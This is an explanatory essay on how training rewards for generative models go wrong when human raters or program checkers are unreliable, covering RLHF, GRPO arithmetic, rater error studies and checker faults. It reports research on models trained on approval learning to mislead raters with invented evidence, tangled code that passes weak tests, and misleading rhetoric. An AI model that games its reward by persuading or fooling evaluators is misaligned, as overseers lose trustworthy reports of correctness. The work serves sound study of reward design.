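# Training signals for novelty and correctness in generative models when human ratings are unreliable

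## What a training signal has to tell apart

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, code or other material in response to a request. Developers usually train one in two stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a very large collection of existing text. During post-training, developers change how the model responds. Much of that change comes through reward. A person or a program gives each output a numerical score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is in effect a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The training signal is whatever information the score contains about the output.

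A person can tell within seconds whether a reply is polite or easy to follow, so a good training signal for those qualities is easy to get. An expert may need days to establish whether a proposed explanation is true or an idea is new, and sometimes this takes an experiment or years of later work. If the signal cannot distinguish truth and novelty from pleasant writing, the model will mostly learn to write pleasantly.

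### What imitation teaches

Models learn fluency easily in pretraining because every page of the training data provides evidence about spelling, grammar and tone. Particular facts are harder to learn, since many of them appear once or not at all.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model fitted to text in this way will produce errors even if the text contains none. Their argument turns the generator into a classifier. Take a set of plausible statements, half of them valid and half erroneous, and sort each one as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The more often this sorting goes wrong, the more errors the model must produce when it writes:

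rate of erroneous outputs ≥ 2 × (rate of missorted statements) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text at the threshold. Both corrections are often small; for a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. Spelling follows patterns, so valid spellings are easy to tell from erroneous ones and the bound is close to zero. Because birthdays follow no pattern, if a fifth of those in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

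A model can escape the bound by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by reproducing its training text word for word. Copying from an error-free collection avoids errors but produces nothing new. Theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues review finds a trade-off between avoiding errors and producing new text: for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text either produces some invalid outputs or fails to cover the full range of valid ones. Nothing in the pretraining objective favours a true statement that the collection lacks over a false one that it also lacks. The objective also trains the model to predict an error repeated on thousands of pages, just as it does any other text.

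Pretraining leaves a great deal of knowledge in the model, though in an awkward form. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with calendar entries and stray web text. A model with post-training answered the same prompt in two tidy sentences. The fact was available in both cases, and post-training visibly changed the presentation.

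### Five qualities, four answers

Fluency is whether a text is grammatical, well ordered and easy to read. Human-likeness is whether a reader would think a person wrote it. Correctness is whether an output's claims are true or its method works as described. Novelty is whether the output's substance, regardless of wording, was absent from earlier work. Insight is whether the output lets a competent reader explain or do something they could not before.

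An invented case shows that novelty and correctness can occur separately. Most of the fish in a small lake died in July, and a researcher asks a model why. The water stayed cool all summer, and the county has already published readings showing almost no oxygen in it. The real cause, which nobody has yet worked out, is a new dam upstream. It held back the spring flood that used to wash dead algae out of the lake, so the algae rotted in July and used up the oxygen. The model gives four answers.

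1. Three smooth paragraphs blame a heatwave, because warm water holds less oxygen. This is the textbook explanation, and here it is false.
2. A bare string of figures and abbreviations reports that oxygen was close to zero.
3. A garbled passage blames shock waves from holiday fireworks. Nobody has suggested this before, and there were no fireworks.
4. A stiff, repetitive text blames the dam, and adds that opening its gates for a week each April would prevent a repeat.

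| Answer | Fluent | Human-like | Correct | Novel | Insightful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heatwave | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| 2. Oxygen reading | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 3. Fireworks | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 4. Dam | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Other combinations are easy to construct. A first count of the dead fish by species would be correct and novel but would explain nothing. If an engineer had already described the dam's effect in a forgotten report, answer 4 would still be insightful but no longer novel. A tired volunteer's misspelt note is human-like without being fluent, and readers immediately recognise plenty of fluent chatbot prose as a machine's. Only insight and correctness are hard to separate, because an explanation has to be mostly right before it explains anything.

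### Three rewards

A person with two minutes would probably prefer answer 1. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards that are easy to confuse in such a case. The true reward measures what developers want, such as correctness. The human reward is an individual rater's verdict, usually made in a hurry. The training reward is an automatic imitation of that rater, which developers need because even hurried people are too slow and expensive to score every output in a training run.

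In their experiments, raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ten minutes to judge a computer program. They were paid more for correct verdicts. For the programs, the true reward came from a full set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. There were 34 tests per problem on average. In a pilot study, raters typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers built a training reward that accepted any program that passed the two simplest tests in the full set. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, this training reward correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the raters correlated with one another (0.63). The true reward correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49. A training reward can therefore match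 human judgement closely and, in doing so, reproduce nearly all of its flaws.

Nobody observes the true reward directly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) studies models that grade other models. It places an unattainable oracle at the top of its scheme, an expensive reference grader below it, and the cheaper grader used in training at the bottom. In practice, a trusted evaluation takes the place of the oracle. This is the slow, expensive judgement that researchers accept as closest to the truth, such as the verdict of several experts without a time limit. Any cheap score that replaces the trusted evaluation is a proxy.

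### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known way to build a training reward is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, with a team of 40 contractors.

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these by plain imitation. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
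2. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, across 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, trained on the rankings to predict which output a person would prefer.
3. The policy answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable.

The third dataset contained no human labels, so by then the policy was training against a prediction of what 40 people would like.

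The signal can still be a useful guide to truth. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But on the harder tasks that Wen and colleagues tested, human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF while correctness barely changed. Training on approval may improve truthfulness only as far as raters can catch the errors, and beyond that improve whatever else they respond to. Lambert treats the reward model as a proxy at best, and warns of over-optimisation, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

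### From scores to a training step

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm for the last step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, for training on mathematics. For each prompt the policy produces a group of outputs, each output receives a reward, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Other terms in the algorithm limit how much a single update can change the policy. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines the standard deviation as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

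Suppose a hurried rater scores the four answers about the lake 8, 4, 2 and 6 out of 10. The mean is 5, and the deviations from it are 3, −1, −3 and 1. Their squares average 5, so the standard deviation is 2.24, and Answer 1 gets a standardized score of 3 ÷ 2.24 = 1.34. Suppose a trusted evaluation would have given the same answers 0, 3, 0 and 9, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3.67.

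| Answer | Hurried score | Advantage | Trusted score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Heatwave | 8 | +1.34 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 2. Oxygen reading | 4 | −0.45 | 3 | 0.00 |
| 3. Fireworks | 2 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 4. Dam | 6 | +0.45 | 9 | +1.63 |

The false answer gets the largest positive advantage under the hurried scores, three times that of the answer about the dam. In the basic form of GRPO, every token in an output shares the same advantage, so training makes both the false claim about the heatwave and the clear sentences around it more probable.

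Because the formula subtracts the mean, a rater who scores every answer two points too high does no harm. Errors that change how answers to the same prompt rank or differ relative to each other do distort the update. If all the outputs in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. For this reason, many developers select problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

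Dividing by the standard deviation raises the advantage of an accepted output most when few outputs in the group are accepted. If a test gives reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and accepts two outputs out of four, each accepted output gets an advantage of 1. If it accepts one out of four, that output gets 1.73, and one out of 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, gets 7.94. Lambert describes a proposal to drop the division because it favours prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Dropping it would also put less weight on the hardest problems, where a single success may be the most valuable output in the group. However, if the test accepts only one output and that output is wrong, the wrong answer gets the same large advantage and is reinforced more than any other output in the group.

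### Where the number can come from

For some tasks, the reward can come from a checker instead of human ratings. A checker is a program that accepts or rejects an output by a fixed test, such as comparing a final number with the known answer or running unit tests on code. Lambert gives the example of a short function for the Fibonacci numbers (each is the sum of the two before it), with tests for the values at positions 0, 1 and 10. The function returns the correct value at all three positions and earns full reward. As written, it would run for centuries on position 100, but the tests don't cover that case.

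A grader is a model that scores outputs in place of a person. On a fixed sample of medical questions, Plesner and colleagues found that grading 1,000 tasks cost from $0.08 to $133.20, depending on the model and how many requirements it checked at a time. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while data from graders has little noise but more bias. If so, a grader's mistakes are more dangerous for training, because they recur in the same direction and the policy can come to depend on them. Human ratings seem more biased than this rule suggests, however, since Wen and colleagues' raters consistently erred towards accepting well-argued wrong answers.

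Execution means running the proposed experiment or building the proposed method, and measuring the result. Delayed outcomes are signs of quality that appear only months or years later. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses citations as a delayed outcome. From 2.1 million papers, it forms 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, in which one paper has clearly more citations than the other. The matching is meant to limit confounders, which are factors other than quality that affect the outcome, such as the size of a field or the age of a paper.

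| Source | Cost | Delay | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating by a person | $1 to more than $10 per judgement (Lambert) | minutes | convincing mistakes that a hurried rater misses |
| Program check | computer time, plus the work of writing the tests | usually seconds or minutes | tests that cover only part of what "correct" means |
| Grader | $0.08 to $133.20 per 1,000 tasks (Plesner and colleagues) | seconds | biases that recur, such as a preference for the grader's own outputs |
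| Execution | researchers' time, computing, materials | hours to months | faulty implementation, chance results |
| Later outcome | little, once the outcome exists | months to years | confounders such as field, age and fashion |

Program checks are the exception in this table because they are quick, take few resources to run, and are often close to the truth, but they exist only where someone can write the test. For other tasks, the signals closest to the truth are the slowest and scarcest. Citations, for example, are plentiful for old papers but don't yet exist for an idea the policy has just produced.

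Training requires so many graded outputs that trusted evaluation of every one is impractical. At the prices Plesner and colleagues use to estimate computing time, an automated grader would score 96,000 outputs for between about $8 and $12,800. Human raters at a dollar a judgement would cost $96,000. An expert who needed one working day for each output would take about 400 years. Developers therefore train on a proxy and use the trusted evaluation on a small sample to estimate how often the proxy is wrong.

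## Measure how far human raters can be trusted

Developers train reward models to imitate human raters and often tune graders to agree with them, so a mistake that raters make consistently can spread to the scores from both. The first step in building a training signal is therefore to test the raters by giving them outputs already known to be correct or incorrect and comparing their judgments with the known answers.

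### A test with known answers

Trusted labels can come from problems with published solutions, a full set of unit tests, or several experts working without a time limit. The outputs that raters judge should come from the model developers intend to train, since raters may catch one model's mistakes and miss another's.

- The error rate is the share of all verdicts that are wrong.
- The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept.
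- Agreement is how often two raters give the same output the same verdict.
- Stability is how closely a rater's second verdict on an output matches the first, some weeks later.

Raters can have a low error rate and still be useless. If 90% of the outputs are right, a rater who approves everything has an error rate of only 10%, but a false positive rate of 100%, because every wrong output is approved. The false positive rate usually matters more for training, because the algorithm makes each wrongly approved output more probable. Only wrong outputs help to estimate this rate, so the test needs plenty of them. A measured rate of 40% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way with 100 wrong outputs, and by about five with 400.

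Raw agreement is also flattering. Two raters who each approve 90% of outputs at random will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between raters, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A high kappa doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, because two raters can make the same mistake.

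### What an approval is worth

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they approve 400 right ones and 200 wrong ones, so an approved answer is right 67% of the time (400 ÷ 600). If the false positive rate rises to 65%, they approve 325 wrong answers, and the figure falls to 55% (400 ÷ 725). In general,

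share of approved answers that are right = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of all answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that raters approve, and f is the false positive rate.

A developer who watched only the approval rate would see it climb from 60% to 72.5%, although the model is right no more often than before. The reward also favors right answers much less. If an approval is worth 1 and a rejection 0, the average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one falls from 0.40 to 0.15.

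Hard problems make this worse because fewer answers are right to begin with. If one answer in ten is right, an approved answer is right only 18% of the time (80 ÷ 440), even at the lower false positive rate. Most attempts at a new scientific explanation probably fall in this range.

### Raters before and after RLHF

The two false positive rates in the example are close to those Wen and colleagues measured in 2024, before and after RLHF. They took their questions from QuALITY, a collection of long passages with multiple-choice questions, and reduced each question to two options. The model had to choose one and argue for it. Their programming problems came from APPS, a set of algorithmic puzzles. The policies were small, with seven billion parameters each, and are now several generations old.

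The researchers sampled 250 problems for each task. Thirty-five experienced readers had up to three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students of computing or electronics had up to ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on human judgments of arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two models.

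| Setting | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The widely quoted increases in false positives, 24 points for questions and 18 for programs, come from the first and last rows. Wen and colleagues calculated them only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift in the mix of problems cannot explain the rise.

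The raters' comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. The model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but afterwards the invented evidence was more relevant and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. One rater wrote four tests, saw the program pass them all and was certain that it was right, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set. Raters put in slightly more effort after RLHF, spending longer on each program (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

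### The failed replication

In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, a critique on the ICLR 2026 blog track, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what this experiment shows about RLHF. They had meant to build on it. Their first run, with the original code, reproduced the main pattern on the questions, as training reward rose while accuracy slipped. But they noticed that a trained model would choose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

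The reason may be that the code cut every story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, which could answer more than 90% of the questions from the full text, to check whether the shortened text still contained enough to answer them. In about 86–88% of examples it did not. During training, the reward model received none of the story, only the question, the two options and the argument. If the policy cannot find the right answer and the reward model cannot recognise it, training can improve little except persuasiveness.

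They then fixed the run that used the general reward. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in a whole story at once, gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose along with the training reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run accuracy had stayed near 50%.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model but removed the full stories again, and accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. They define the problem as reward going up while accuracy goes down, so by their definition it was absent even without the full stories. The full stories explain why accuracy could rise so far, but the slight fall in the original run may have had another cause, such as the older model. Still, a reward that climbs while accuracy stays near chance is fairly close to what Wen and colleagues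 reported.

Wen and colleagues replied that realistic human evaluation involves truncation and limited information, because people don't have time to check a long text. They also pointed out that human judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the full text of the story. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other aids for checking an argument, and that the published paper never mentions the restrictions. The reply is stronger for the reward model than for the policy, because real raters are often hurried, but few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer.

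The critique did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain with the task-specific reward, which produced the 24-point rise, although that reward model also never saw the story. It also did not retrain the programming model, where the flaws were milder. The code for that model cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs that people find hard to read. Computing time was part of the reason for these omissions, since each corrected run occupied eight specialised processors for about three days.

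The measurements of the raters are still valid, because people judged those outputs with the full passage in front of them. Before any RLHF, they accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers and 30% of the wrong programs. After the policy was trained against a reward computed without a way to check the answers, they accepted 65–70% of the wrong answers. The experiment can no longer establish how much these rates would rise under ordinary RLHF, in which both the policy and the reward model have the information they need. In the only setting that anyone has repaired, the policy could get its reward by answering correctly.

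Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and separate evidence supports this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more frequent on the Marketplace benchmark. The blind reward model is also less artificial for research than for reading comprehension, because someone rating a truly new result has no passage to check it against.

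### Confident wording

An answer's tone can also mislead raters, even without any RLHF. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to respond cautiously or assertively, or gave them no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked each output for factual errors and other faults. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of the outputs themselves.

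| Tone requested | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive outputs contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The crowdworkers reported over half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious text, about a fifth as many in ordinary text and less than a tenth as many in assertive text. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which helps explain why they contained fewer errors but hardly explains why the crowdworkers reported more. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their labels are not perfectly neutral, but their bias would have to be very large to account for a gap of 22 points.

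The instructions had told crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of outputs and a median of more than £13 an hour, so the typical pair took less than three minutes, which left little time to look anything up. In a related experiment with similar outputs, crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa, which the researchers consider good. But crowdworkers who all miss the same errors will also agree, so high agreement doesn't show that their ratings were accurate.

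A single overall score further obscures factual errors. When Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores with separate marks for each type of error, refusals to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. This may partly be because good answers sound more assured, but a policy trained on such scores can still score higher by sounding assured.

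One remedy is to have models express doubt, but this helps raters only as far as the model can tell when it is likely to be mistaken. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this in a task that people carried out with an AI partner. When the researchers added hedging to exactly those messages that were wrong, people's acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%, but this required knowing in advance which messages were wrong. When the hedging followed the model's own uncertainty, it appeared in 29 wrong messages and 13 right ones, and no difference from the unhedged messages was statistically significant.

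### Experts disagree, with others and with themselves

Expertise removes some of these errors, but experts still disagree with each other. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which tests models on research-level mathematics, pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 68.9% of the time on whether a proof showed mathematical insight, a yes-or-no question on which random answers would agree 50% of the time. Their scores for overall progress, from 0 to 3, had a kappa of 0.40. The benchmark's regular graders may be more reliable because they know their own questions better. In *GTBench* (2026), where experts graded proofs in graph theory, the kappa for one pair fell from 0.77 to 0.48 when the models wrote out their reasoning step by step. The experts differed over how much credit an incomplete proof deserves.

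Experts may also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate seven research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh, a control taken from a recent paper in the participant's field, was the same both times. Participants did not know that an idea would return. They rated each idea on nine scales, which produced 7,938 ratings in total.

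On a scale from 0 to 10, the reliability of the overall score for the control idea was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everybody repeated their first score exactly. The typical error in a single rating was 1.585 points. A comparison of two ratings contains two such errors, so the smallest change that one can confidently call real is

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

A scientist may score the same idea 4 in March and 8 in April without having changed their mind. Ratings of originality were about as stable as the overall score (weighted kappa of 0.60), but ratings of clarity were much less stable (0.28). The weight participants gave each quality in their overall score did not change detectably.

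Zhang and colleagues call the movement drift, meaning that standards shift over time. The evidence for drift is thinner, because the average score for the control idea rose by 0.44 points with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the true change could be zero. The researchers also used the first ratings to tune a grader, which then picked six ideas for each participant's second session. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first six, but when the researchers subtracted each person's change on the control idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points.

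That result is a good warning against comparing raw scores from different months, but its interval of −0.77 to 0.45 allows for a modest real improvement. Nearly half of the ideas were the same in both sessions, which would shrink any gain. The study's firmest finding is that a single rating from one expert is a noisy, weak label for a research idea, even before considering whether the idea will work when carried out.

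If the same rater scores a whole group in one sitting, GRPO cancels out a uniform shift in the rater's standards but not random error. When two outputs in a group differ by one point in true quality, a random error of 1.6 points on each rating will often reverse their order.

### Marking down the most novel work

Averaging many ratings reduces noise but would not remove a prejudice that the raters share. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found signs of a shared prejudice against new ideas. They worked with a US medical school that was inviting short proposals for research on endocrine disease. Each of 142 accomplished researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, out of 150, for likely impact on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them. This produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs.

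A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical papers. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but too much lowered it, mainly among the most novel fifth of proposals. Over the whole range, the fitted score dropped by 2.7 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel.

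Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators at random but could not do the same with novelty, so they controlled for topic, length, the author's publication record and other features, which limited this part of the analysis to 689 pairs. They also accept that highly novel proposals might have worse prospects on average, in which case the low scores would be fair, and the proposals' true quality is unknown. But scores varied no more for the most novel proposals than for the others, so evaluators seem to have marked the novel ones down consistently, and adding more evaluators would only measure the same penalty more precisely.

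The evidence on expertise is firmer because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random. Evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest from it, probably because specialists notice more flaws. The closest experts' rankings differed from the full panels' by an average of 32 places out of 150. Among the best proposals, the differences looked more like finer judgement than noise.

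Both effects can distort training. If a rater takes two points off the most novel output in a group, that output may get a negative advantage. Severity also distorts training when different experts score different outputs in a group, because whichever output goes to the expert closest to the subject loses a point. Developers can avoid this by having one rater score the whole group, or by correcting for each rater's usual scoring level and closeness to the subject.

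### What helps, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to give raters more time. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, but Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes. They earned up to $3 per verdict. At that maximum rate, a 15-minute verdict would cost $15, and 96,000 outputs would cost $1.4 million. The experiment did not vary the time limit, so it doesn't show how many false positives the extra time would remove.

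Using several raters helps less than one might expect. Suppose three people vote on each answer in the worked example, and their errors are independent. If each person has a false positive rate of 40%, the majority accepts 35% of wrong answers, only slightly fewer than one rater would. If the rate is 65%, the majority accepts 72%, because voting amplifies errors that most raters make. The majority also accepts more of the right answers, so an approved answer is still right about 55% of the time, but this takes three times as many ratings. In practice, raters' errors are rarely independent, which makes the gains even smaller.

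Tools and sources help if raters use them. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run each program on inputs of their choice, but they still accepted 30% of the wrong programs that the model wrote before RLHF. An AI assistant can do some of the checking, but whether it helps depends on what it shows the rater. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested this with raters who checked factual claims. When the assistant showed its verdict with its evidence and reasoning, raters did worse than unaided raters on the claims it got wrong. The study found no such over-reliance when the assistant showed only evidence or search results, or both sides of a debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns of the same danger when an answer comes with a persuasive explanation. Assistance can still save expensive time. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus*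 (2025), a collection of AI-written proofs with human grades, reported that AI summaries made them faster and better at finding errors, and the summaries did not significantly change how often the judges agreed with the summarising model's own verdicts.

Domain experts notice more than other raters, but they are scarce, and one expert's verdict is seldom enough. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined assessments of ten advances produced by OpenAI's models and found no confirmed substantive error that remained unresolved. Confidence in that finding rests on formal checking by computer, reconstruction of the arguments by people, later reuse by other mathematicians and public correction. The human review also needed correcting, and the audit concludes that reviewers' judgements must stay as open to revision as the proofs. Few organisations could do this for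 more than a handful of outputs.

Selecting raters costs much less. Wen and colleagues hired 20 people to judge programs, tested each on ten programs, and kept 10 people after dropping those who cheated or were careless. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes a similar filter for people who would label how certain a text sounds. In each language, 15 people labelled 15 texts that the researchers had already labelled. The researchers kept the six most accurate people, then chose three of them based on how long they had taken.

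Testing the chosen raters is also cheap. A set of 400 wrong outputs, mixed with 400 right ones so that raters can't pass by rejecting everything, would cost at most $2,400 at $3 a verdict, plus the cost of establishing which outputs are right. Developers need to repeat the test during training with fresh outputs from the policy, since the raters' false positive rate may rise as the policy's errors change. Repeating a few items in every round will show developers whether the raters' standards have changed.

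## Check correctness by program, and estimate the checker's errors

A checker applies the same test to every output, so it is unaffected by confident prose and much else that misleads human raters. However, it tests only what its author wrote into it.

### What a pass certifies

For a question with a short answer, the checker extracts the final answer from the output, usually from a marked box, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a stored answer. A pass shows only that the two answers match under the checker's rules. The reasoning may still be wrong, because a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or a lucky error, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

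Checkers of this kind mostly err by rejecting right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker and grader errors. In one audit it cites, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, usually written in an unexpected language, format or notation. In another, stored answers were rewritten in mathematically identical forms, as one might write 0.5 for 1/2, and four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. That audit also identified a checker that accepted wrong answers that were off by one whenever the stored answer was 10,000 or more.

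Unit tests more often make the opposite error, accepting wrong programs, because a pass shows only that a program gives the right outputs for the chosen inputs. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of repairs to real software, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Adding tests can catch more errors, but the new tests need checking too. When a language model wrote them, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution.

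Proof assistants are much stricter. Lean, the best known, is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs so exactly that a small program, the kernel, can check every step.

1. Someone translates the problem into a formal statement.
2. The policy writes a proof in Lean.
3. The kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems.

A proof that passes the checker establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to read that statement to judge whether it is the intended one. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard theorem into an easy or false one. Any statement about all even primes greater than 2 is trivially true, because no such primes exist.

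Such faults are common. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems and got 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 were mechanically certified faults, such as counterexamples, vacuous theorems and unsound axioms. Automatic translation brings the same risk into training. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates a model's answer into Lean and then tries to prove it, and 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Lean still saves experts a great deal of work, because they only have to check the statement, which is usually far shorter than its proof.

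### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a checker gives reward 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Let p be the share of outputs that are correct, a the false positive rate, and b the false negative rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the checker rejects. A correct output earns 1 with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, so

expected reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

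Suppose an output is correct with probability p, and the checker accepts a wrong output with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. A perfect checker would give an expected reward of p, but these errors change it to a + (1 − a − b)p. GRPO removes the constant a when it subtracts the group mean. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7p. A correct output earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the gap between them is 0.7 instead of 1.

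GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the size of the effect. In a large group where half the outputs are correct, the checker's errors reduce the average difference in advantage between a correct and a wrong output from 2.00 to 1.41. Where only one output in ten is correct, the same error rates reduce it from 3.33 to 1.58, so hard problems lose more than half the signal.

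*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J for the factor 1 − a − b and predicts three outcomes. If J is positive, the policy still learns, but more slowly. If J is zero, as when the checker is a coin toss, training has no direction. If J is negative, wrong outputs take over. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors reproduced the boundary at zero. However, J does not capture everything. Gupta and Joshi report that runs with J = 0.3 ended with a score of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

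Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how random verifier errors during training affect a policy. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and reversed the test results for whole groups of outputs with a chosen probability. They then scored the trained policy with the correct tests on 90 other problems. When trained without errors, it passed 89% of the tests. The score stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, and within about two points at 30%, but dropped substantially from 40%. The confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is possible.

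Independent errors did more damage. When the researchers reversed 10% of individual outputs or individual test results, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 and 0.854 respectively, although each figure comes from only two runs. One likely reason is that an independent error can reward a single output in a group where every output is wrong. In a group of eight, that output gets an advantage of 2.65. If the whole group is reversed, all the rewards are still equal and the policy learns nothing.

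Other models tolerate wrong rewards less well. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Results from Qwen models may also overstate how well the method works. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on the same test from random rewards, and one explanation is that it had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

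If developers know a and b, they can undo the average effect:

corrected reward = (reward − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

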